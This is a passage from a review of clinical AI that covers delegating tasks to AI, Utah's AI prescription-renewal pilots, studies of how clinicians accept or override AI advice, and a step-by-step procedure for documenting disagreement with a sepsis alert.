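| Known human errors | Where do clinicians tend to go wrong? | Not used here, because pathologists' difficulties vary too much |

The team considers the type of task first, because it can rule out delegation. Jia and colleagues consider image reading more suitable for delegation than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change from hour to hour. The team then specifies the inputs, outputs and patients, and considers the remaining factors together.

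AI models of this kind tend to be overconfident, so the developers have to calibrate their confidence scores so that samples scoring 0.9 are classified correctly 90% of the time. Even then, one in ten of those samples would be misclassified, which is far too many, so the cut-off for releasing results without a pathologist's review has to be much higher. The camera examination adds a second check. If the software gives a normal result with high confidence but the doctor who looked inside the bowel saw something abnormal, a pathologist reviews the sample.

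The expected benefits are faster results for patients and more time for clinicians to spend on difficult cases. Accuracy may also improve. It is unusual for sensitivity and specificity to rise together, but Jia and colleagues cite a retrospective study of breast screening in which sharing the work in a similar way raised sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with radiologists working unaided.

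A fall in caseload can overstate the time saved. According to Jia and colleagues, 30% to 40% of large bowel samples are normal. Suppose that 350 of 1,000 samples are normal and the system can safely sign off 210 of them. The pathologists' caseload falls by 21%, but if a normal sample takes two minutes to read and an abnormal one eight, their working time falls by only 7%, from 5,900 minutes to 5,480.

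In this example, abnormal samples would also rise from 65% to 82% of those that pathologists see. Jia and colleagues worry that trainees would have too few simple cases to learn from, and that clinicians who rarely see a normal sample might start to find disease where there is none. A hospital could guard against both by sending pathologists a random selection of the samples that the system would have signed off. This would use up part of the time saved, but it would also let the hospital audit the system's decisions.

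Using COBIx as a delegated system is still a proposal. Two of the authors co-founded Histofy, a company in the same field, and hold shares in it. A third does occasional work for the company.

### Signing off normal images

Jia and colleagues describe a simpler version of the same idea, a scheme by Smith and colleagues for chest X-rays. The software reports an X-ray by itself only if it is highly confident that the image is normal. All other X-rays, including those it is unsure about, go to a human through the hospital's usual reporting process.

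Jia and colleagues object that this rule ignores the patient's history. If a GP refers a heavy smoker who has been coughing up blood, a radiologist should read the X-ray, however normal the software rates it. The rule also leaves the hospital to name someone who can switch off automatic reporting, perhaps the radiologist on duty, and someone to check a sample of the normal reports. If a fault comes to light, the reports already sent out need a second reading, so the system must be able to list them.

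Screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the back of the eye, suits delegation for similar reasons. The input is a photograph and the question is narrow. Lawton and colleagues list it among the diseases that AI can detect as well as human experts. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists retinal AI among 21 billing codes that Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, proposes to move to a new payment track in 2027.

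A clinic that let the software clear patients on its own would need to refer every patient with a positive result or an unreadable photograph to an eye specialist. It should also count the unreadable photographs. If the software cannot grade the photographs of a tenth of patients, 1,000 screenings produce 100 referrals on top of those for positive results.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further by letting AI authorise medicines. The state can suspend some of its rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions, and its first pilot of AI prescription renewal is with Doctronic. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

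The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms on which the system can renew prescriptions. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle. The system compares the label with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

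The system passes a case to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the answers conflict, or if the case is complex or falls outside guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors. But if the system cannot match the patient to the label or read the prescription, it gives the patient an email address for technical support. This is a poor fallback, because someone about to run out of heart medicine needs a doctor or a pharmacist at that point.

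Only the state office and the company can end the agreement early, and either can do so at any time. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after the fact, asked for an immediate suspension in April 2026, but the state refused. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah did drop two drugs from the list.

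Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah was due to reduce doctors' involvement in three phases. Doctors would check the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy received them, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. A clinician was therefore still approving every renewal, so the pilot counts as action after approval, although headlines called it autonomous.

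Two accounts of the phases differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes 250 reviews for each class of drug, but the agreement requires 250 patients in all. The second difference is important because the original list had about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. The list also included blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and a good record with allergy tablets would show very little about how safely the system renews those.

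TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's results for the first five months as percentages, without the number of cases. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and transferred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Doctors considered 69% of the transfers appropriate and the rest overcautious.

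Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure, 97%, for the share of renewals that either the first or a second doctor found appropriate. Only cases the first doctor had questioned went to the second, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review. They also judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about.

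If the system sent out 1,000 renewals in a month of the final phase and performed as it did in these results, neither doctor would have approved about 30 of them without more information. A 5% to 10% sample would typically include two or three of those. The monthly review could also reach a case too late to reverse the renewal, because a patient with a 30-day supply might already have finished the tablets.

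*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update after about three months, records no reports of serious safety incidents. It rates the known disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most, and reports that there is not yet robust evidence of benefit. The absence of serious incidents is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the AI acting alone, because a clinician authorised every request.

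In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. One, from August AI, will also renew prescriptions. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that it will start with about 148 medicines and that outside evaluators will assess it. Another, from Expect Fitness, drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists review the plans at first. The third, from Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals. Its app examines photographs of a patient's face and can issue a first prescription for acne from a list of eight creams and gels.

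Nolla's phases resemble Doctronic's, but the conditions for moving between them are much clearer.

| | Doctronic, repeat prescriptions | Nolla Health, acne |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors check every case before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors check every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Doctors check a sample | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |
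| Test for moving to the next phase | Names the measures but sets no pass mark | At least 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed hard stops |
| How a patient reaches a doctor | Can ask for one at any point | Can message one in the app at any time |

A hard stop here requires the app to refer a patient to a doctor if the patient should not have the drug. Holland & Knight reports that two physicians review each prescription in Nolla's first phase, and HealthDay adds that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews.

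A numerical pass mark is an improvement, but the hospital or regulator has to define agreement before the results come in. Doctronic's pilot would fail a 95% test if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but pass if either doctor's did. The rule on hard stops is also less strict than it sounds, because an app that misses none in 100 patients could still have a true rate as high as about 3 misses per 100. If only five of those patients should have been stopped, the test provides little evidence that the safeguard works. A hospital can address this by adding invented patients whom the system should refuse and checking that it refuses every one.

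A test result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more of the cases it had been overcautious about. That might well help patients, but the new version would approve some renewals that the old one would have sent to a doctor, so the 91% would no longer describe the system in use. Jia and colleagues want every update to prompt a review of the delegation criteria. If an update makes the system act alone more often, the hospital should go back a phase and have doctors check the newly approved cases before anything reaches the patient.

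## How clinicians respond to right and wrong AI advice

A doctor who checks an AI's output protects the patient only if she accepts it when it is right and catches it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested how well clinicians do this by using invented cases, by using stored images and recordings of real patients whose diagnosis is known, and occasionally by studying working clinics. Invented cases let researchers decide when the advice is wrong, but a mistake harms nobody, so participants may take less care than they would at work. In a clinic the pressures are real, but someone has to judge afterwards whether the advice was right.

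### Trusting a label that the results contradict

Physicians can keep accepting wrong AI advice despite repeated evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians, who each treated 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI had supposedly identified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive to it, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered, so they could have discovered the mistake by keeping track of the outcomes.

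| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "barely sensitive" patients who got it | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug's effectiveness, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Physicians' average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
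| Physicians' average rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In Experiment 1 the labels also distorted the evidence. The physicians withheld the drug from many of the patients labelled barely sensitive, so only about 14 of those 30 recovered, compared with about 19 of the 30 labelled highly sensitive. A physician who judged the AI only by how many patients in each group recovered would have concluded that it was right. Similarly, if a hospital's tool marks some patients as unlikely to benefit from a treatment and staff then give them less of it, those patients' poor results will seem to confirm the label.

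The physicians' error in Experiment 2 is harder to excuse, because about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the physician did. The physicians still believed that the drug worked, and that it worked better in the patients the AI had picked out. The AI's labels caused the difference between those two ratings. But the experiment can't show how much of the belief in the drug itself came from the AI, because no group of physicians worked without labels, and people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway.

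The physicians had no patient history and no knowledge of the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested, so deferring to it at first was reasonable. Vinas and colleagues accept that some of the behavior they saw may have been sensible caution, but that does not explain why the ratings were still wrong after 60 patients. The team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, so the effect may be due to labels in general more than to AI.

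In Experiment 1, physicians' attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on which patients they treated, and neither did how reliable they thought this AI was. Asking hospital staff how they feel about AI therefore probably won't identify those at risk of accepting its wrong advice.

*Do as AI say*, an older web experiment, also found that physicians' decisions varied with the advice they received, but it tested only eight cases and its sample leaned towards less experienced doctors.

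### Wrong overrides outnumber wrong acceptances when the tool is good

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) measured how often the same clinicians followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. Experiments in which the advice is always wrong can't measure the second error. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors in Seoul looked at 100 stored images of eardrums and decided whether each showed a hole from chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they read the same images in a new order, with the AI's answer on the screen. The AI classified 95 of the 100 images correctly.

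In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the doctor's first reading differed from the AI's answer. At the second reading, the doctors switched to the AI's answer in 79.2% of those cases, and 95.9% of the answers they accepted were correct. They rejected the AI's answer in the other 104 cases and were correct in 31.7% of them.

| | Professors (3) | Senior trainees (5) | Junior trainees (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
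| Correct without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Correct with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| First reading differed from the AI's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
| Accepted the AI's answer in those cases | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Correct after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

When a tool is right 95% of the time, most departures from it are bound to be mistakes, however careful the doctor, so the 31.7% does not prove that doctors should not override. A fairer test is to compare the doctors' answers in those 104 cases with the AI's. Based on the published counts, the AI was right in approximately 64 to 69 of them, so by rejecting its answer the doctors lost a net 30 or so correct diagnoses.

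The counts also show that the doctors did not follow the AI blindly. When they had first disagreed with it, they switched to its answer about 85% of the time if it was right, and only about 30% of the time if it was wrong. Even so, 129 diagnoses were wrong in the session with AI. In about 100 of these, the doctor had rejected correct advice, and in at most 25, the doctor had accepted wrong advice. A tool that is right 19 times out of 20 gives its users far more opportunities to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

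These figures need some caution, because Yi and colleagues did not directly observe whether the AI changed a doctor's mind. They counted advice as accepted if the doctor's second reading matched the AI's, but that reading came three months after the first, and some answers would have changed anyway. In 33 cases, a doctor first gave the correct answer, later saw the AI give the same one, and still chose a different answer. The AI was also wrong about only five images, so the figures for wrong advice depend heavily on what those five looked like. The team excluded every image on which two experts disagreed, which probably made the task easier than real work.

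Doctors gave up their own answers much less readily in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine patients with an internal camera, judged 96 recorded videos with and without AI software that coloured suspicious areas on the screen. The results cover 1,034 decisions.

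| Answer without AI | AI's output | Decisions | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 corrected, 154 still wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 still right, 20 changed to wrong |
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 still right, 11 changed to wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 corrected, 79 still wrong |

In the study's headline figure, examiners disregarded correct advice in 16% of cases. This is the 154 decisions that stayed wrong plus the 11 that became wrong, divided by all 1,034 decisions. As a share of only the decisions with correct advice, the figure is 19%. The paper's summary also reports that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but its tables show that the 9% is a share of the decisions that changed. About 4% of the diagnoses that were correct without AI became incorrect with it.

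When the AI was right and the endoscopist was wrong, the endoscopist followed the correct advice only 36% of the time, compared with about 85% in the ear study. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One possible reason is that the ear doctors had three months to forget their first answers, whereas an endoscopist may have had to contradict an answer she had just given. Another is that a patch of colour on a video is easier to discount than a named diagnosis. In interviews, endoscopists often could give no more specific reason for disregarding the AI than that it "did not feel right".

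Roser and colleagues raise the possibility that "blind trust" in a good system might do better than this, and estimate that about 16% more cases would have been correct. The net gain would have been smaller, at 110 decisions or about 11%. Endoscopists who always followed the AI would have got those 165 decisions right, but got wrong the 55 in which they were right and the AI was wrong. This is still a large gain, and it challenges the assumption that a human check always adds safety. But the trial used selected videos of a single condition, and always following the AI would leave nobody to notice if the software began to fail.

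### What experience changes

The ear study gives some support to relying on senior staff to catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and their own first reading had differed from it, professors adopted its answer in 2 of about 14 cases, and junior trainees did so in 9 of about 20. The professors were also right much more often when they overrode the AI. In the 26 cases where they rejected its answer, they were right in 11 and the AI was right in 13 to 15, so overriding made them only slightly less accurate in those cases. Junior trainees were right in only 8 of the 48 cases where they rejected the AI's answer, while the AI was right in at least 33.

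The senior trainees were less accurate than the professors without AI but more accurate with it, mainly because they accepted more of its correct answers. After seeing the AI's answers, the professors also changed some correct answers of "neither" to chronic infection or fluid, and they wrongly reported fluid more often than the trainees did. There were only three professors, so this could reflect one person's habits.

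The Barrett's study gives even less reason to rely on seniority. Its four experts corrected 28% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, while the 18 non-experts corrected 38%. The experts were hardly better at resisting bad advice, giving up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 5 of 18 cases, compared with 15 of 52 for the non-experts. They were also more confident than the non-experts, whether or not they were right.

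A hospital could reasonably let a junior doctor use a tool like the ear software but require her to ask a colleague before overriding it. It should not assume that the colleague will be right because he is senior. Medical qualifications did not help in the experiments with invented patients either, since the false labels misled physicians much as they had misled the public.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

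Clinicians can accept some parts of a recommendation and reject others. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to choose treatments for four past patients with sepsis, using the patients' real records. An AI gave advice on both fluids through a drip and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

Some clinicians ignored the AI and others trusted it, but many followed one part of the advice and rejected another, or delayed part of it until they could see how the patient responded. The paper's term for this is negotiation. One patient, a 76-year-old woman, was on a ventilator and had low blood pressure. The AI advised more vasopressors and no change in fluids, whereas most of the senior doctors who judged her case without AI wanted more fluids and no change in vasopressors. A doctor who increased both would have followed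 half the advice, so a log with only "accept" and "reject" buttons would record the decision incorrectly either way.

The study can't show whether negotiating led to better treatment. The researchers deliberately picked moments when the AI disagreed with common practice, and nobody knows which treatment would have been best for those patients. But partial acceptance matters when interpreting results from real clinics, where it is very common.

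### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a supervised year. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check the notes as the officer writes them, and shows the result as green, yellow or red. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red is a soft stop, meaning the officer has to view and acknowledge the advice before continuing.

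Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. Of these officers' patients, 3.8% later reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other officers' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues work for Penda and for OpenAI, which makes the language model. A more basic problem is that the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, and reviewers who see only the notes may count better writing as better care.

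During the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who used it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. That may well be true, but officers may also have learned what to write to avoid a red response.

A randomised trial then tested whether a nearly identical tool improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not. Failures included patients returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds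 of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could therefore rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

A panel of six experienced Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the AI's advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. They also judged whether each officer's response to the advice was justified.

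| Officer's response to the red alert | Alerts | Responses the panel considered justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The most common failure in these clinics was that officers did not carry out good advice, or carried out only part of it. The red alert forced them to look at the advice, but they carried it out in full only about one time in five. This may partly explain why patients did no better, although recovery also depends on much that happens outside the clinic.

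The panel may have been too hard on the officers. A record might not show that a patient had refused a test or could not pay for it. Doctors who have just rated advice as good may also be slow to accept a reason for departing from it. The panel looked only at red alerts, so its review does not cover mistakes that the tool passed as green.

### When clinicians stop looking

A clinician who never opens a tool has no advice to accept or override, and so may not appear in the override log. Penda had this problem with an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when an officer asked for it. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda then made the tool run automatically, so officers no longer had to open it, but the red alerts show that they still did not always act on its advice.

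Use fell much further in an emergency department. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a *Nature Medicine* paper on SHAKED, a system built on several language models. The trial lasted four weeks and included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a chance of about 29% four hours later. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

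Yesil blames fatigue, which fits the decline within each shift. But fatigue within a shift can't by itself explain a decline over four weeks, because doctors start each shift afresh. Some may have decided that the tool was rarely worth the clicks. The doctors were also selective, with nearly three times the odds of using the tool when they were asking for a radiology opinion. Whatever the cause, a low override rate in such a department wouldn't be reassuring, because doctors who disagreed with the tool or had no time for it would mostly be missing from the figures.

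Clinicians have shown similar resistance to older kinds of decision support. Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, reviewed 20 randomised trials, mostly of rule-based systems, and found that clinicians followed between 17% and 74% of the advice. Reasons for not following it included alert fatigue, lack of time, and uncertainty about how the system worked and how to override it.

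One trial in the review shows why a compliance figure needs a comparison. Clinicians who saw advice about blood pressure did what it recommended in 49.9% of cases, but clinicians in the comparison group did the same in 34.6%. At most about 15 percentage points of the compliance was due to the advice. Patients still benefited, with blood pressure falling by an average of 14.6 points, compared with 11.7 in the comparison group. Advice that clinicians follow only half the time can therefore be useful, and a hospital that looked only at how often its staff departed from it might have switched the system off.

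### Explanations

A common proposal for reducing both kinds of error is to have the AI explain its advice, so that doctors can accept sound answers and reject unsound ones. In the intensive care study, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when a chart showed which measurements had most influenced the AI's assessment of the patient's condition. Explanations also made clinicians more confident in their own decisions.

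Greater confidence helps patients only if the decision is right, and Sivaraman and colleagues could not tell which decisions were right. They therefore could not have detected whether convincing explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Every clinician also saw the advice without an explanation before seeing it with one, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tool.

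Poor explanations can also push clinicians away from AI advice. In interviews reported in *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians who could no longer follow the system's reasoning often went back to their own assessment. That is a sensible reaction to an opaque tool, but it can lead them to reject correct advice that is hard to explain. For now, explanations are better justified as a way to help clinicians find and check the evidence themselves than as proof that an answer deserves trust.

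### Confidence scores

A confidence score addresses the problem more directly, because clinicians could focus their scrutiny on the outputs the AI is least sure of. The Barrett's study supports this indirectly. The software gave no score, but its colouring sometimes stayed steady on the screen and sometimes flickered. The colouring was steady in 82.2% of the cases in which endoscopists correctly changed their minds, but in only 37.5% of those in which they changed them wrongly. Flickering was therefore a rough warning that the AI might be mistaken. Endoscopists who followed the AI into an error tended to be unsure themselves, which suggests that these cases were hard for both people and software, and that a score would be lowest where doctors most wanted help.

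Displaying confidence scores can also do harm. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) describes a breast cancer study in which high scores increased clinicians' trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which made them less accurate. Low scores reduced trust and slowed decisions. Before displaying scores, a hospital should check them against its own patients. Once the scores are in use, it should track errors among the high-scoring outputs, because staff are likely to stop questioning a result marked "95% sure".

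### Forming one's own view first

In the interviews, a large proportion of physicians preferred to complete their own assessment before using the system to question it. Others used the advice as a starting point, and one said that "it immediately gives me a direction in which I think". Hiding the output at first is meant to prevent this anchoring.

Preference is not evidence of better decisions, though, and the Barrett's figures suggest a drawback. When endoscopists' unaided answers differed from the AI's and they kept their own, 50 of those answers were correct and 154 were wrong. People who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice as well as bad. With a less accurate AI, the same habit could easily have preserved more correct answers than wrong ones, and if the tool were wrong half the time, the habit would look like good judgement.

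Penda's designers found another problem when they tested the timing of the tool's advice. At first they considered running the check only when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. They moved the check to the moment the officer finished each part of the notes. The officer can still think first, but the advice arrives before she has told anyone her decision.

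For images, reading the case before seeing the AI's answer therefore remains a sensible default, because nobody else has heard the reader's first opinion and the reader can revise it without embarrassment. This works less well if staff treat the AI's answer as a formality once they have recorded their own. When the answers differ, the reader needs to look at the case again, and the hospital needs to know how often readers change their answer as a result.

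### A fall in overrides with no clinicians involved

No clinician accepted or rejected any AI advice in the study by Yu and colleagues, although they report the most striking improvement in this field, a fall in the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. They attribute the fall to a system that takes account of the AI's confidence and how clear its explanations are, and they refer to greater clinician trust.

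The researchers took 6,689 records of patients with heart and circulation problems, treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and had a language model produce a diagnosis for each. They scored each diagnosis with a formula and counted it as overridden if the score fell below a threshold.

The formula combines the model's self-reported confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one in the hospital's records, and whether the diagnosis is a suitable length. Their weights depend on how clear the model rates its own explanation. For explanations rated highly clear, confidence counts for 50%, similarity for 30% and length for 20%, and the diagnosis needs a score of 0.55 to pass. For example, a diagnosis of suitable length with a confidence score of 0.9 and a similarity score of only 0.2 would get 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.20, or 0.71, and pass comfortably despite bearing little resemblance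 to the doctors' diagnosis.

The rate fell to 33.29% after the team adjusted the weights and thresholds. Such adjustments can lower the rate without making any diagnosis more accurate, and a threshold of zero would eliminate it. The formula rarely overrode confident diagnoses, but confidence is the largest part of the score in most cases, so this finding shows that the formula worked as designed, not that clinicians trust confident answers.

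A hospital could not use this rule on a new patient because it requires the final diagnosis, which the clinician is still trying to reach. Yu and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and plan to compare its results with real physicians' overrides. They would also need to count how many of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, because a rule that halves overrides by accepting more wrong diagnoses would make patients less safe.

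## The override procedure, from disagreement to record

A clinician who disagrees with a tool's output usually has a few minutes to act and no agreed procedure to follow. In 2025, Lawton and colleagues asked regulators and hospitals to write guidance on these disagreements. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, report that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Their publisher, the AI Now Institute, is a critic of the AI industry.

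A workable procedure has eight steps. Most guard against failures that researchers have seen in practice, but nobody has tested the whole sequence in a trial.

1. Notice the disagreement, and put into words what the output indicates and what you would do instead.
2. Check that the tool is meant for this patient and that the data it used are correct and recent.
3. Ask what you know about the patient that the system does not, and what it may have picked up that you missed.
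4. Accept the output, change it, reject it, defer the decision until a set time, or get a second opinion.
5. Act, and make sure that any order has really gone through.
6. Record what you did and why.
7. Tell the colleagues who will act next and, where it matters, the patient.
8. Report the output if you suspect a fault.

### One case from alert to note

Suppose the invented sepsis alert goes off at 2.10 p.m. for a 58-year-old man who came in yesterday with severe asthma. He is sitting up and talking, so the nurse doubts the alert. She still repeats his observations and calls the ward doctor, because the hospital's statement of use requires both steps after every alert.

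The doctor arrives at 2.30 and opens the details. The man is an adult on a medical ward, so the tool is meant for him. It has used a pulse of 118, a breathing rate of 24, a temperature of 37.1°C and a raised white cell count, and all four are correct. She can check them only because this screen shows what set off the alert, and many screens don't. TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* reports that clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York dismissed fewer alerts once the first screen showed how much each factor had contributed. The article gives no figures, and fewer dismissals are an improvement only if the alerts were right.

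She knows two things the tool did not take into account. At 1.50 p.m. the man inhaled salbutamol, which speeds up the heart, and since yesterday he has been on steroids, which raise the white cell count. Asthma explains the fast breathing. But an infection can set off asthma, and steroids can hide a fever, so sepsis is still possible even though every number has another explanation.

She examines him, finds no sign of infection, and defers the decision until 3 p.m. By then his pulse is 98 and his breathing rate is 20, and she rejects the alert. If the pulse had stayed high, she would have asked a senior doctor to see him. The senior doctor should examine him before hearing the tool's finding, so that the second opinion is independent.

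Her note reads:

> 3.05 p.m. A sepsis alert fired at 2.10 p.m. His pulse was 118, breathing rate 24, temperature 37.1°C and white cells 15. I checked these and they are correct. Salbutamol at 1.50 p.m. could explain the pulse, steroids since yesterday the white cells, and asthma the breathing. He is not confused. I found no sign of infection, and this morning's chest X-ray is clear. I deferred the decision to 3 p.m., when his pulse was 98 and breathing rate 20. I then rejected the alert and gave no antibiotics. He needs hourly observations until 7 p.m. Call me, or the on-call doctor after 5 p.m., if his temperature reaches 38°C, his upper blood pressure falls below 100 or he becomes confused. I have told the nurse and the patient. I have reported that the alert may be reacting to salbutamol.

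The doctor who takes over at 5 p.m. and sees the alert go off again most needs to know which facts the tool lacked and which signs should reopen the decision. Writing only "clinical judgement" would have been quicker, but it would not help that doctor. The note also records the deferral separately from the rejection, so an auditor can see that there was a reason for the man's 30-minute wait.

### Emergencies and silent systems

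The eight-step procedure is too long to follow when a patient is collapsing. A clinician who acts without any alert has a different problem, because the screen shows no output to respond to.

| | In an emergency | When the system is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Say aloud what you are about to do and why, so that a colleague can object | Treat the worry as you would if the tool did not exist |
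| Act | Treat the patient, or stop the device and put its safe state in place | Call for help or start treatment by the usual route |
| Check the tool | Leave this until the patient is safe | Afterwards, see whether it had scored the patient, when, and from what data |
| Record | A colleague notes the time, and you write the reason before the shift ends | Mark "acted without an alert", because the software will not create an entry by itself |
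| Report | Phone the person in charge of the tool at once if it could endanger someone else | Report a miss if the tool covers the condition and had the data it needed |

An emergency override has to work even when the person using it is distracted. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, staff at an English hospital described an alert about blood clots that appeared for every medicine. Nobody could prescribe until they had completed a clot assessment, or selected an override and given a reason. One prescriber entered a batch of medicines and forgot to select the emergency override for potassium. The prescriber found out only when a colleague asked why the patient had none. If software blocks an order, it should keep a warning on the screen until someone resolves the block.

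Clinicians also need to know what a tool cannot detect. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a chest sensor that UC Davis Health tried on a cancer unit whose patients were at risk of strokes caused by bleeding in the brain. The hospital told nurses that the sensor could help catch these strokes early. It measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, but Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, points out that these change late in a stroke. Slurred speech and difficulty waking the patient come earlier, and the sensor measured neither. A nurse who notices slurred speech should therefore give no weight to the absence of an alert. The hospital later decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

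### Most of the kidney alert's overrides were deferrals

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked at how doctors in 15 US primary care clinics responded to an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. When a doctor opened the patient's record, the alert recommended starting a blood pressure medicine or raising the dose, with orders for the medicine and a blood test already ticked. To close the alert, the doctor had to accept it, choose "remind me next visit", or pick a reason for overriding it.

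The alert fired 1,243 times, and the software recorded 742 of these (59.6%) as overrides.

| What the doctor chose | Recorded as | Times chosen | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | Override | 283 | Deferral |
| Will review chart | Override | 188 | Deferral |
| Will discuss with patient | Override | 179 | Deferral |
| Other | Override | 81 | Depends on the comment, if there is one |
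| Will order different dose | Override | 11 | Override, by changing the advice |
| Remind me next visit | Deferral | 182 | Deferral |

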